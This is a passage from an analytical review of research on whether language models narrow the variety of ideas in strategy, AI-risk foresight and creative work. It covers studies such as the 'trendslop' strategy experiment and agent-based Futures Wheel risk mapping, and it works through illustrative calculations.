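Most of the experiments set small tasks, such as writing a metaphor, finding a use for a brick or inventing a product for students. Research proposals are larger, but each one still stands alone. A strategy is a set of choices that an organisation makes together, often years before it learns whether they were right. Planning for the effects of AI has the same difficulty on a bigger scale. Few studies compare people and models on work of this kind.

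### What makes a strategy harder to judge than a product

A rater can score a desk organiser on its own, but strategic options affect one another. A low price may be profitable if a company also cuts its range to a few versions of its product and makes them in huge numbers, but may ruin a company that keeps its full range. Raters who score the low price and the short range separately may rate both as bad and miss that they make a good strategy together.

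The right choice also depends on the organisation. A firm with three months of cash can't pursue a long-term strategy, even if such strategies are good in general.

A strategy's value also depends on how rivals respond. Suppose five companies compete in a market where premium customers are worth 60 a year in total and budget customers 40, and companies that pursue the same customers split that value equally. If one model advises all five to go premium, each earns 12. If only one of them then switched to budget customers, it would earn 40. With three premium companies and two budget ones, each earns 20. Advice that is sound for one company can therefore be poor if all of them follow it, so variety matters across companies as well as within one company's list of ideas.

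Real strategies are also hard to evaluate, because feedback comes late and no objectively correct answer exists at the time of the choice. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Allen and McDonald in which models beat human decision-makers, but in simplified strategy games with defined payoffs. The paper still gives reasons to expect models to do well in real strategy, such as their ability to combine many weak signals and the number of comparable companies and markets in their training text. It also cites a 2024 finding that a "silicon crowd" of models rivals elite groups of human forecasters. But accurate forecasters should converge on the same answer, so the accuracy of a pool of forecasts is little evidence of how varied a pool of strategic options would be.

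### What a proof has that a strategy lacks

Mathematics is at the other extreme. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it and announced the next day that every step was valid.

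Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). This is a far stricter test than asking another model whether an argument looks convincing.

The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a model can contribute an original idea to a very hard problem. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof shows much less about idea diversity, because one valid proof is enough. Suppose each session has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof. If the sessions try different routes, the chance that at least one of 5,000 succeeds is above 99%, and the checker can easily discard the failures.

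Strategy has no such filter. The earlier formula for the best of N ideas assumed that somebody recognises the best one. If ratings match eventual worth only partly, with a correlation of r, the formula becomes

expected worth of the chosen idea = mean + r × spread × e(N)

Take the invented crowd and model from before (means of 5.0 and 5.5, spreads of 1.0 and 0.7), with 100 ideas from each.

| Correlation between rating and eventual worth | Crowd's chosen idea | Model's chosen idea |
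|---|---|---|
| 1 (a perfect check) | 7.51 | 7.26 |
| 0.66 | 6.66 | 6.66 |
| 0.2 | 5.50 | 5.85 |
| 0 (a random pick) | 5.00 | 5.50 |

The crowd's wider spread helps only if the correlation is above about 0.66. The groups in Girotra and colleagues' experiment judged their own ideas no more accurately than the level in the third row, so that row is not especially pessimistic. Generating ten times as many ideas would hardly help either. At a correlation of 0.2, the crowd's chosen idea improves from 5.50 with 100 ideas to 5.65 with 1,000.

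So the argument that only the best idea counts is weaker for strategy than for products that a company can test cheaply. The other reason to want variety, that similar ideas tend to fail together, is stronger for strategy, because an organisation that can't tell which option is right has more reason to avoid relying on one kind. The model's higher mean in the example is also an estimate, only as reliable as the ratings behind it.

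Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. AI's success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how good a model's strategies are, and it doesn't show how varied they are.

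### Seven models and one fashionable answer

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested how models choose between opposed strategies, such as putting long-term or short-term growth first, or using technology to replace workers or to assist them. They ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. The researchers expected varied choices if the models were responding to the details of each situation, but the seven models usually clustered on the same side.

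The models favored positions that sound better in current management writing, such as assisting workers and thinking long-term. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina compares the models to a new MBA graduate who repeats what is popular instead of what suits the company.

The models often kept a strong preference for the same strategy when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons of each option. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of one. University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, which summarises the study, advises managers to treat such mixed answers as a warning sign and to work out the risks and benefits of each option separately.

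According to the same summary, describing the company in detail reduced the bias only modestly. IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* goes further, reporting nearly identical recommendations regardless of industry, context or level of detail. In both accounts, the facts that should determine a company's strategy had little influence on the advice.

The researchers attribute the preference to training text in which words such as "augmentation" have pleasant associations and words such as "commoditization" have unpleasant ones. This is plausible, but post-training could produce the same pattern, since raters who read the same business press would reward the same words. Under either explanation, there is little reason to expect that switching to another company's model would help much, and in this test it didn't.

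A moderate bias on each choice can produce a very narrow set of strategies, because a strategy combines several choices. Suppose a company faces seven independent choices between two options, which allows 128 possible strategies. If each session picks the fashionable option 90% of the time, 48% of sessions produce the same strategy, and the effective number of strategies is about 10. If managers split 60:40 on each choice, only 3% choose the most common strategy, and the effective number is about 111. These figures are invented, and real choices are not independent, but they show why testing one choice at a time can understate the lack of diversity.

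The study tested how models choose between two options, which is a different task from generating them, so it offers limited evidence about pools of ideas. A model that nearly always recommends assisting workers could still include replacing them in a list of ten possibilities, and the researchers suggest using models to produce alternatives and find blind spots. The bias would matter most when each session gives a single recommendation, which is likely to be the option the model usually picks.

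The other limit is that the comparison, as the researchers and the press describe it, is between models and does not include managers who faced the same dilemmas. Managers follow fashions too. If 90% of them also chose the long term, the models would be reproducing a human habit, as they may be when they compare time to a river. The fashionable choice may even have been right in most of the scenarios. It is harder to explain in these ways why context hardly changed the models' answers, but showing that managers respond to context more than models do would still require testing managers.

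### Mapping what could go wrong with AI

The closest direct test of people against models concerns the future of AI itself. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, asked both to foresee the consequences of four products:

- a chatbot companion for lonely people, which companies already sell
- a soft toy that answers children's science questions
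- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative
- an app, so far only a concept, that matches people who want an assisted death with providers

The method was the Futures Wheel, a planning exercise that starts from one development and repeatedly asks what would happen next. For example, if many people use griefbots, families might hold fewer traditional funerals, and religious communities might then lose one of their roles. After three rounds, the effects usually concern society as a whole.

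Six agents did the exercise, all running GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. The researchers gave each agent a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. Each agent built its own wheel without seeing the others', then sorted its consequences into risks and benefits. Another model removed duplicates from the six lists of risks. The researchers ran this process 30 times for each product. An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot. After the benefits were set aside and duplicates removed, 27 risks remained for the toy and 47 for the griefbot.

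The human participants were 42 experts and 42 laypeople, recruited on Prolific, who worked alone on a web version of the wheel. The experts worked in relevant jobs, for example as teachers for the toy and psychologists for the griefbot. Only 24 experts and 24 laypeople worked without AI help, six of each per product. The others could ask for AI suggestions, and they covered every product except the chatbot.

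A separate group of 170 professionals then rated the agents' risks, and another 120 rated the human ones. Neither group knew whether a risk came from a person or a model. The table compares the agents with the people who had no AI help. The first row gives the share of ratings in which the professional judged the risk systemic, meaning it could affect society or international markets at scale. The other rows are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

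| | Toy, agents | Toy, people | Griefbot, agents | Griefbot, people | Death app, agents | Death app, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic | 86% | 68% | 78% | 52% | 78% | 63% |
| Severe | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.68 | 3.40 | 3.78 | 3.54 |
| Likely | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Novel | 2.88 | 3.11 | 2.95 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.98 |
| Found only in this product | 3.02 | 3.54 | 2.82 | 2.91 | 2.87 | 3.54 |

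The agents' risks were more often systemic and somewhat more severe than the human ones. They were no more novel, and for the toy and the app they were clearly less specific to the product. The experts' ratings in the appendix do not support the paper's summary, which describes the human risks as more likely, more severe and consistently low in novelty.

The headline comparison also makes the agents' lead look larger than the individual ratings do, because it gives each risk a single verdict and so turns a moderate difference in opinion into an extreme one. By that count, 84% to 100% of the agents' risks were systemic, compared with 12% to 50% of those from unaided people, apart from the experts' risks for the death app, all seven of which were systemic. For the griefbot, the experts' 12% came from 2 of 17 risks, yet raters judged unaided people's griefbot risks systemic in 52% of individual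 ratings.

The agents' instructions also favoured them on this measure. In the third round, their prompt asked for systemic consequences, each with a significant impact, and gave essentially the same definition that the raters used. The web version led people through first-, second- and third-order consequences, a looser request. People wrote things like "Sales could go down" and "Loneliness / vicious cycle", while the agents wrote about judicial systems around the world facing an overload of cases about AI avatars. Some of the difference is therefore due to the agents answering a more specific question.

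### Who covers more ground?

Fröhling and colleagues measured the range of each pool by having a model put every risk into one of six categories: political, economic, social, technological, environmental or legal. Their diversity index is the Shannon entropy of the category shares divided by its largest possible value, ln 6. It is 0 if all the risks fall into one category and 1 if they divide evenly among the six.

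| Product | Agents | Experts alone | Laypeople alone | Experts with AI | Laypeople with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.28 | – | – |
| AI toy | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Griefbot | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Death app | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The agents' pool was the most varied in every case except the risks for the toy, where the laypeople's was more varied. For the griefbot, the agents' index of 0.71 corresponds to about 3.6 effective categories, and the experts' 0.20 to about 1.4. People with AI help came closer to the agents on the griefbot but not on the toy. With six people in each group, these differences could easily come from who happened to take part.

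The pools also differ in size, which makes the index hard to compare. For the death app, the experts named seven risks and the agents named 26. Combining the pools for the four products makes their sizes more similar. The last row shows the effective number of categories, calculated from the counts in the appendix.

| Share of risks | Agents (110 risks) | Experts alone (64 risks) | Laypeople alone (66 risks) |
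|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Economic | 6% | 11% | 9% |
| Social | 56% | 78% | 67% |
| Technological | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Environmental | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legal | 23% | 5% | 18% |
| Effective number of categories | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The agents still name a wider variety of risks than people do, though their lead is smaller than for the griefbot alone. Fröhling and colleagues write that political and economic concerns were entirely absent from the human responses, but in these counts people named 13 economic risks and two political ones. The agents named seven of each, so economic risks made up a larger share of the human pools. Five of the agents' political risks concerned the death app. Most of the agents' extra variety came from legal risks.

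The agents also did not always produce more than the experts. For the chatbot, the appendix lists 30 risks from the six experts and 25 from the agents.

The column for laypeople in the diversity tables may also include experts. The appendix lists the risks that unaided people gave for each product and marks each one as an expert's or a layperson's. With both groups together, these lists have 14, 14, 18 and 20 entries, exactly the sizes that the diversity tables give for laypeople alone. This matters because the one case in which people beat the agents is in that column.

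A more basic objection is that six categories are a coarse measure. Legal risks about consent and about import rules count as the same kind, as do 20 different social risks. Deng and colleagues used 28 categories for fitness products alone. The definition in the agents' prompt may also have spread their answers across categories, since it mentions international markets, public health, security and fundamental rights.

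### The same risks under different names

The agents' lists are less varied than their length suggests. In the toy's list of 27 risks, the decline of critical thinking among young people appears three times, as critical thinking, critical analytical skills and critical reasoning. About eight of the chatbot's 21 risks are versions of worse mental health or weaker mental health care. These repeats remain because the model was instructed to merge only items with exactly the same meaning. In one run, this step removed two of 27 risks and lowered the average similarity between them from 0.342 to 0.336.

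Some risks also recur across products. Damage to social cohesion appears in all four lists, and strain on health systems features prominently in the lists for the chatbot, the griefbot and the death app. These could all be real dangers, but they fit almost any technology that people might become attached to. Consistent with this, raters found the human risks more specific to the toy and the app. Similarly, in the strategy study, a detailed description of the company changed the advice very little.

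Repeating the process did not widen the range much. The mix of categories was almost the same in every run, with an average similarity above 0.95. As the researchers pooled more runs, the number of different risks rose at first but levelled off after about 20 runs. They regard this as a good balance between diversity and saturation, and I agree if the goal is a reproducible tool. But runs 21 to 30 cost money and added little for anyone who wants a wide pool.

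Fröhling and colleagues report no such curve for people, and groups of six are too small to draw one from. Six more psychologists might have named the same risks or doubled the list. The researchers also don't count how many of the psychologists' risks the agents had already named, so we can't tell whether the two lists overlap or complement each other.

The one-word attitudes may have contributed to the sameness. Pessimistic agents listed mostly risks and optimistic agents listed more benefits, but an attitude gives a model no new subject matter. In the product experiments, the personas that widened the pool of ideas had jobs, hobbies and places. The researchers suggest trying roles such as activist, engineer or carer next.

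A better model might not solve the problem by itself. In ten trial runs for each of three models, GPT-5 wrote about 122 consequences per run, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 mini and 84 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All three concentrated on social effects and almost never mentioned the environment, so pooling their answers would not have fixed this. The 84 people on Prolific also neglected the environment, which means this failure is not unique to models. Nobody has repeated the comparison with current models, which are considerably stronger than these three.

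### What seven specialists added

The researchers then interviewed seven people whom they call domain leaders, each about one of the three less established products. The term somewhat overstates their standing, since four were doctoral candidates, but they had studied subjects such as grief technology, children's learning tools and palliative care. The interviewees reviewed the risks the agents had identified, discarded those they considered unclear or not systemic, and added missing ones.

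The specialists judged about 75% of the agents' risks to be systemic, compared with 93% in the larger group's ratings. They discarded some risks as too generic, such as data breaches, which could happen with any AI product. Others seemed unlikely to result from the technology; one specialist, for example, doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion. The specialists also praised the breadth of the lists, and one said they had never thought of some of the risks in that way.

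They added 19 risks to the agents' 85 for these products. If a child tells only the toy about abuse, the school and the police may never find out. Children may grieve when a company discontinues a toy they love, and discarded toys add to electronic waste, the only environmental risk anyone in the study raised. A griefbot could take over funeral arrangements from families and religious communities. Local governments could use the death app to pressure vulnerable groups, and women with poor access to health care might be steered toward it more often than men.

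Many of these additions start from a particular person's situation, whereas the agents mostly started from a system such as health care, trade or the law. This fits the idea that people bring knowledge of specific cases. But the specialists had the agents' lists in front of them, and noticing a gap in a list is easier than writing the list. Seven specialists starting from a blank page might have missed many of the 85. The study shows that the agents' pool was incomplete, but not that a human pool of the same size would have been more complete.

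Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should generate a broad range of possibilities and people should judge them. For products, Terwiesch and colleagues recommended nearly the opposite, with people finding the problems and models proposing solutions. Both could be right, since listing a technology's possible effects draws on general knowledge of how institutions work and people often find unmet needs through their own lives. The specialists' additions suggest that identifying risks also takes some personal knowledge, which could be left out if people only filter a model's list.

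### How far this reaches

The four products are consumer services, and the risks come from how people use them. The researchers say they left out risks arising from the capabilities of the underlying models, though many debates about the future of AI center on those risks. A strategy also needs responses to risks, such as a law, a technical standard or a decision not to sell the product, and the study didn't ask people or agents to propose any.

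Related work on expert panels and scenarios also supports using models alongside people. Fröhling and colleagues cite Davidson's 2024 comparison of human and simulated panels that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Davidson found that AI could reproduce and extend the experts' brainstorming. Fröhling and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ferrer i Picó and colleagues, who found that adding generative AI to scenario writing can bring in more perspectives and stimulate debate. A government or company could not tell from either study whether 100 model-written scenarios would cover as many different futures as scenarios from 100 people.

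## What happens to a group's ideas when its members use a model?

Most institutions will ask people for ideas, and many of those people will use a chatbot while they think, so few institutions will have to choose between 100 people and 100 model sessions.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. About 88% of those who could request an idea did so. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

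Access to one idea from the model raised stories' ratings for novelty by 5.4% and for usefulness (how suitable and publishable a story was) by 3.7%. Access to up to five raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. But the stories also became more alike. Their similarity to the centre of their group's pool rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and by 0.72 with up to five. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each rise was about a tenth of that range.

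The benefits went to the weaker writers. Everyone first took the Divergent Association Task, the test that asks for ten unrelated nouns. Among people with low scores, access to five ideas from the model raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and the usefulness by 11.5%. Among people with high scores it changed almost nothing, and Doshi and Hauser found no sign that the model lifted the best stories above what creative people wrote alone. An organisation that will use only its best idea would gain little, since the average rose and the range narrowed but the best stories did not improve.

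The study's design may exaggerate the narrowing, because every click sent GPT-4 the same one-line request. This is much like the one-idea sessions that produced the least varied product ideas. Writers who could talk to the model might have steered it in different directions.

### Nine people, one toy

People's ideas can converge even when they write their own prompts. In experiments by Lee and Chung, each participant submitted one idea for a task such as choosing a gift or inventing a toy from a brick and a fan. Some used ChatGPT, some used web search and some had no help. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) later measured how varied each pool of these ideas was.

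Knowledge at Wharton reports that only 6% of ChatGPT users' ideas in the toy task were unique, compared with 100% of ideas from people without it. Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Across five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons.

Partly similar toys also count as overlapping, so the 6% figure doesn't mean that 94% of people proposed the same toy. The gap between 6% and 100% is still large, and outside help alone does not explain it, since Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts. A more likely cause is that many participants gave ChatGPT similar prompts and so drew on the same probabilities. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4's ideas were more diverse but still far less diverse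 than people's.

### Why the average effect is small

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. AI use made the output slightly more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, a difference of a third of a standard deviation between the two groups. If you picked one piece made with AI and one made without it, the AI piece would be the more typical of its pool about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. An earlier analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), also found that working with a model lowers idea diversity, while creativity rises slightly.

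The small average effect is compatible with the nine identical castles, partly because the effect varies by task. It was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Designing a toy that must contain a brick and a fan is a tightly defined problem, and most strategy briefs are defined problems too, so the average probably understates the effect a planning team should expect.

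Average similarity also barely changes when several people submit the same idea. If nine of 100 submitted ideas are the same, only 36 of the 4,950 pairs are identical. The average distance therefore falls by less than 1%, even though anyone reading the list would notice the repetition.

Repetition also grows with the number of users. If 9% of the people who ask a chatbot arrive at the same idea, about one person in a team of ten users will have it, and nobody will notice. In an industry of 10,000 users, about 900 people will have it. The average similarity is the same in both cases, which is why de Rooij and Biskjaer describe the effect as subtle in single instances and consequential across many users.

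The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the analysis found a small but significant loss of diversity in essays and artworks published after AI tools spread, compared with those published before. In a few studies, people's ideas also stayed more alike in later tasks done without the model. Both findings rest on few studies, and de Rooij and Biskjaer call them tentative.

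Merely seeing a model's ideas can have the opposite effect. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025), more than 800 volunteers saw example uses for an object, such as a tyre, and were each asked for one new use. The examples came from earlier participants or from ChatGPT. Groups that saw many AI examples gave more diverse answers than groups that saw only human ones, though a scoring program rated the answers no more original.

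The comparison group probably explains part of this. People who saw no AI examples still saw their predecessors' ideas, so they could drift toward one another, while ChatGPT's examples added ideas from outside the group. A crowd whose members saw no examples at all would be a stricter test.

### Scientists who use AI

The largest body of field evidence comes from science. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI methods from their titles and abstracts. It flagged 310,957 of 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

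The researchers turned papers into embeddings, drew batches with and without AI, and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its farthest paper. By this measure, the range of the AI papers was 4.63% narrower. Papers that cite the same AI paper also cite one another 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many separate groups are working on the same popular problems.

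Hao and colleagues present this as a contraction of science, but the AI papers they compared with other papers make up only 0.75% of the total. A narrow subset doesn't shrink the whole range unless it displaces other work, and the comparison cannot show whether it does. The researchers also say they cannot fully establish cause. Most of the period predates chatbots, so the evidence mainly concerns tools that analyse data, such as image classifiers, and little of it concerns software that proposes ideas.

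In their analysis, the likely reason for the narrowing is the availability of data. Scientists adopted AI more in fields with abundant data, while topic, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to adoption. A tool that creates data for neglected subjects should then widen research. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has done this by giving researchers predicted structures for proteins that had none. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins grew by 15% to 40% relative to proteins with known structures, but found no such shift yet in early drug development.

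### Which part of the work should people keep?

Common advice, which Meincke gives too, is to let people think first and bring in the model afterwards. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested several ways of doing the second step. They asked 486 people in the UK for new uses of car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. Three groups first wrote an idea alone, then worked with GPT-4.1:

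- In the first group, the model rewrote the idea, which could have at most ten words.
- In the second, it offered suggestions that people could use to improve the idea themselves.
- In the third, it offered analogies from other fields and then asked questions that pushed people to develop the idea.

A fourth group used an ordinary chatbot as they liked, and a fifth had no help. Four specialists from a carmaker's innovation department rated the quality of every idea. Diversity is the ideas' average distance from the pool's centre. Ownership is how strongly people felt the idea was theirs, on a scale of 1 to 7.

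| Help | Quality | Diversity | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| Model rewrites | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 |
| Model suggests | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| Model asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 |

Having the model rewrite people's own ideas produced the best ideas but the least varied pool. Thinking first is therefore not enough to keep ideas varied if the model then rewrites them. In a sample of 20 conversations from this group, 90% of people accepted the rewrite without adding anything. Some of the narrowing may be stylistic, since one model phrased nearly all the final texts.

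Questions from the model improved people's ideas over what they produced unaided, without making the pool of ideas less diverse. One participant started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls. After learning from the model that the cameras also work in low light and infrared, the participant turned the idea into a system for detecting threats. People found answering questions much more demanding than having the model rewrite their idea.

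The ordinary chatbot also gave a varied pool, but its ideas were no better than unaided ones, and Maier and colleagues suspect that some people strayed from the task. In a second experiment, 640 people proposed products for university students. Questions again gave a more varied pool than one-step rewriting, but the ordinary chatbot's pool was more varied than both. Suggestions had narrowed people's ideas in the first experiment, but now gave a more varied pool than either form of rewriting. The advantage of questions over one-step rewriting is therefore fairly firm, while the ranking of the other modes depends on the task.

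Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, asked where one person should step into a process that AI otherwise runs. Each story passed through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh session of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage. All-human stories were much more diverse than all-AI ones (0.53 against 0.19, measured as average distance between stories on the same prompt), but readers rated them less creative, at 4.35 out of 7 against 5.10. The researchers then gave people one role and left the rest to the model:

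| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the drafts | 0.214 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.278 |
| Wrote the plan | 0.358 |
| Revised the drafts | 0.401 |

Human review, which is what many firms mean by keeping a human in the loop, added almost nothing. The model mostly ignored the reviewers' advice. Human planning closed about half of the gap between all-AI and all-human stories, and the ratings stayed close to the all-AI level.

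Revising gave the most diversity, but the comparison favours it because people revised each story twice and planned it only once. Revisers also left their own wording in the final text, which raises an embedding-based diversity score. The planners' wording had passed through five model stages, so the remaining diversity in their stories more likely reflects what the stories were about. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from six chains for each of four prompts and a model from 2023.

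These results seem at odds with the car-parts experiment, where the model's rewriting narrowed ideas that people had started. The length of the human contribution may explain the difference. Each plan had at least 60 words and included characters and a conflict, which the model mostly kept. A ten-word idea leaves the model to supply nearly everything, and the researchers had told it to make the idea more original.

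Other experiments fit the view that ideas stay varied when people decide the substance and the model builds on it, for example by explaining a writer's own metaphor, as in Dong and Yakura's experiment, or by solving a problem that a student had picked. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) cites a study by Chen and Chan in which advertisements became 60% more similar when a model wrote them and 32% more similar when it only reviewed them. To reduce this similarity, the paper proposes giving each user an AI partner with a different persona, so that colleagues do not all consult the same one.

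Most of these studies compare people who use a model with people who work alone. In an office, the alternative to a chatbot may be a colleague, and colleagues cause fixation too. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* instead compares people working with an AI to people working with another person (68 pairs). Participants wrote stories and found uses for objects.

### Each user gains while the pool narrows

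Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off. Suppose ten colleagues each submit an idea. Using a model raises the rating of a person's own idea by 3 points, but it also narrows the pool of ideas, which takes 1 point from each of the ten. Each person therefore gains a net 2 points by using the model, whatever the others do. But if all ten use it, each gains 3 points and loses 10.

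In general, the dilemma arises when

c / n < g < c

where g is the user's own gain, c is the cost of one person's use to the whole group, and n is the size of the group. The first condition is easier to meet in a large group, because each person bears a smaller share of the damage. The second is the uncertain one. If the cost to the group is smaller than the user's gain, everyone should use the model and there is no conflict.

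Nobody has measured c for a real institution. Doshi and Hauser measured the ratings and similarity of stories, not what a narrower pool costs a publisher. Their result for the most creative writers suggests that the group has a small gain, not a loss, if only the best story counts. The private gain is easier to see in science, where researchers who use AI publish more papers, receive more citations and are promoted earlier, although able scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI.

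An institution can change g by changing what it rewards. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write short stories and 400 write pitches for a digital camera. Half had to use the chatbot GPT-5 mini at least once, and the other half wrote alone. Within each half, some could earn a bonus for meeting a quality standard, and others competed for bonuses for only the most original entries.

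Among chatbot users who wrote camera pitches, the originality bonus produced a more diverse pool on six of seven embedding measures. The effect on the stories mostly went in the same direction but could be due to chance. People who competed on originality still used the chatbot but copied less from it. In their pitches, a median of 67% of short word sequences came from the AI, compared with 87% for people paid for quality. The pitches by people who competed on originality had somewhat lower technical quality.

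The bonus didn't remove the effect of the model. Chatbot users' texts were significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 tests across both tasks and both kinds of bonus. The two bonuses differed in more than one way, since one was a contest with few winners and the other went to everyone who passed. An organisation that asks staff to be original without a contest may see a smaller effect.

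After editing, chatbot users' stories varied in wording almost as much as those of people writing alone, but their content, as measured by embeddings, was still less varied. College applicants may show the same pattern, even though they have good reason to stand out. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. They proposed that models make wording more varied while ideas grow more alike.

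In Jo and Raghavan's data, the people who copied most from the chatbot had also used such tools most.

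## What could be lost if institutions replace deliberation with generated options?

When an institution asks people for options, they usually also argue, learn what others will not accept and sometimes change their minds. Political theorists call this process deliberation. A model can produce options without it. How much an institution loses by relying on a model depends on how much deliberation the model replaces, and public records show only part of that.

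### What governments already do

*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, gathers examples from Germany, Switzerland and the UK. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude. He gives the chatbot unstructured thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the result and repeats the process, often four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information rules, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

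In the UK, *New Scientist* obtained seven prompts that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had given to ChatGPT. In one, he asked why small and medium businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The government also built its own assistant, Redbox, which had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because commercial products had become freely available to many departments.

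In all of these cases, models assist people. The closest known case to a model supplying a whole policy is the suspicion that a chatbot suggested the formula behind the US tariffs of April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the odd rates, and it matched the answer several chatbots gave when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the link unprovable.

Bodies that consult citizens are also only beginning to use AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, examined 50 cases for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* and found that 32 were pilots or one-off projects, most of them local. The tools summarise contributions, help people write them, moderate discussions or draft consensus statements. It is harder to find documented examples from foresight units, the offices that explore long-term change for governments.

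Full replacement may therefore be rare. But assistance can displace conversations without anyone deciding that it should. A minister who gets three more ideas from a chatbot in the evening may not ask three colleagues the next morning. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and AlgorithmWatch cites research that describes undocumented chatbot use in public administration as already widespread.

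### The same gap in every list

Suppose a model's lists leave out one good option for 30% of policy problems, whoever asks. If ten institutions rely on that model, all ten miss the option for 30% of problems. If ten separate panels each have an independent 30% chance of missing it, the probability that all ten do is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million.

Whether institutions use the model or independent panels, on average three in ten miss the option, so the model is no worse for any one of them. But with independent panels, at least one institution nearly always finds the option, and the others can copy it.

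Real panels are not independent, since their members read the same newspapers, went to similar universities and follow the same fashions. Suppose that for 10% of problems no panel in the country would think of the option, and that the panels' other misses are independent. Each panel still misses the option 30% of the time, but now all ten miss it about 10% of the time. The panels' advantage over the shared model falls from about 50,000-fold to threefold. It would vanish if all the panels missed the option on the same problems.

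Models' outputs also vary between sessions. If an option appears in one session out of 100 and each of ten institutions runs 30 sessions, each institution has a 26% chance of seeing it, but there is a 95% chance that at least one will. Only omissions that persist across sessions create the shared risk.

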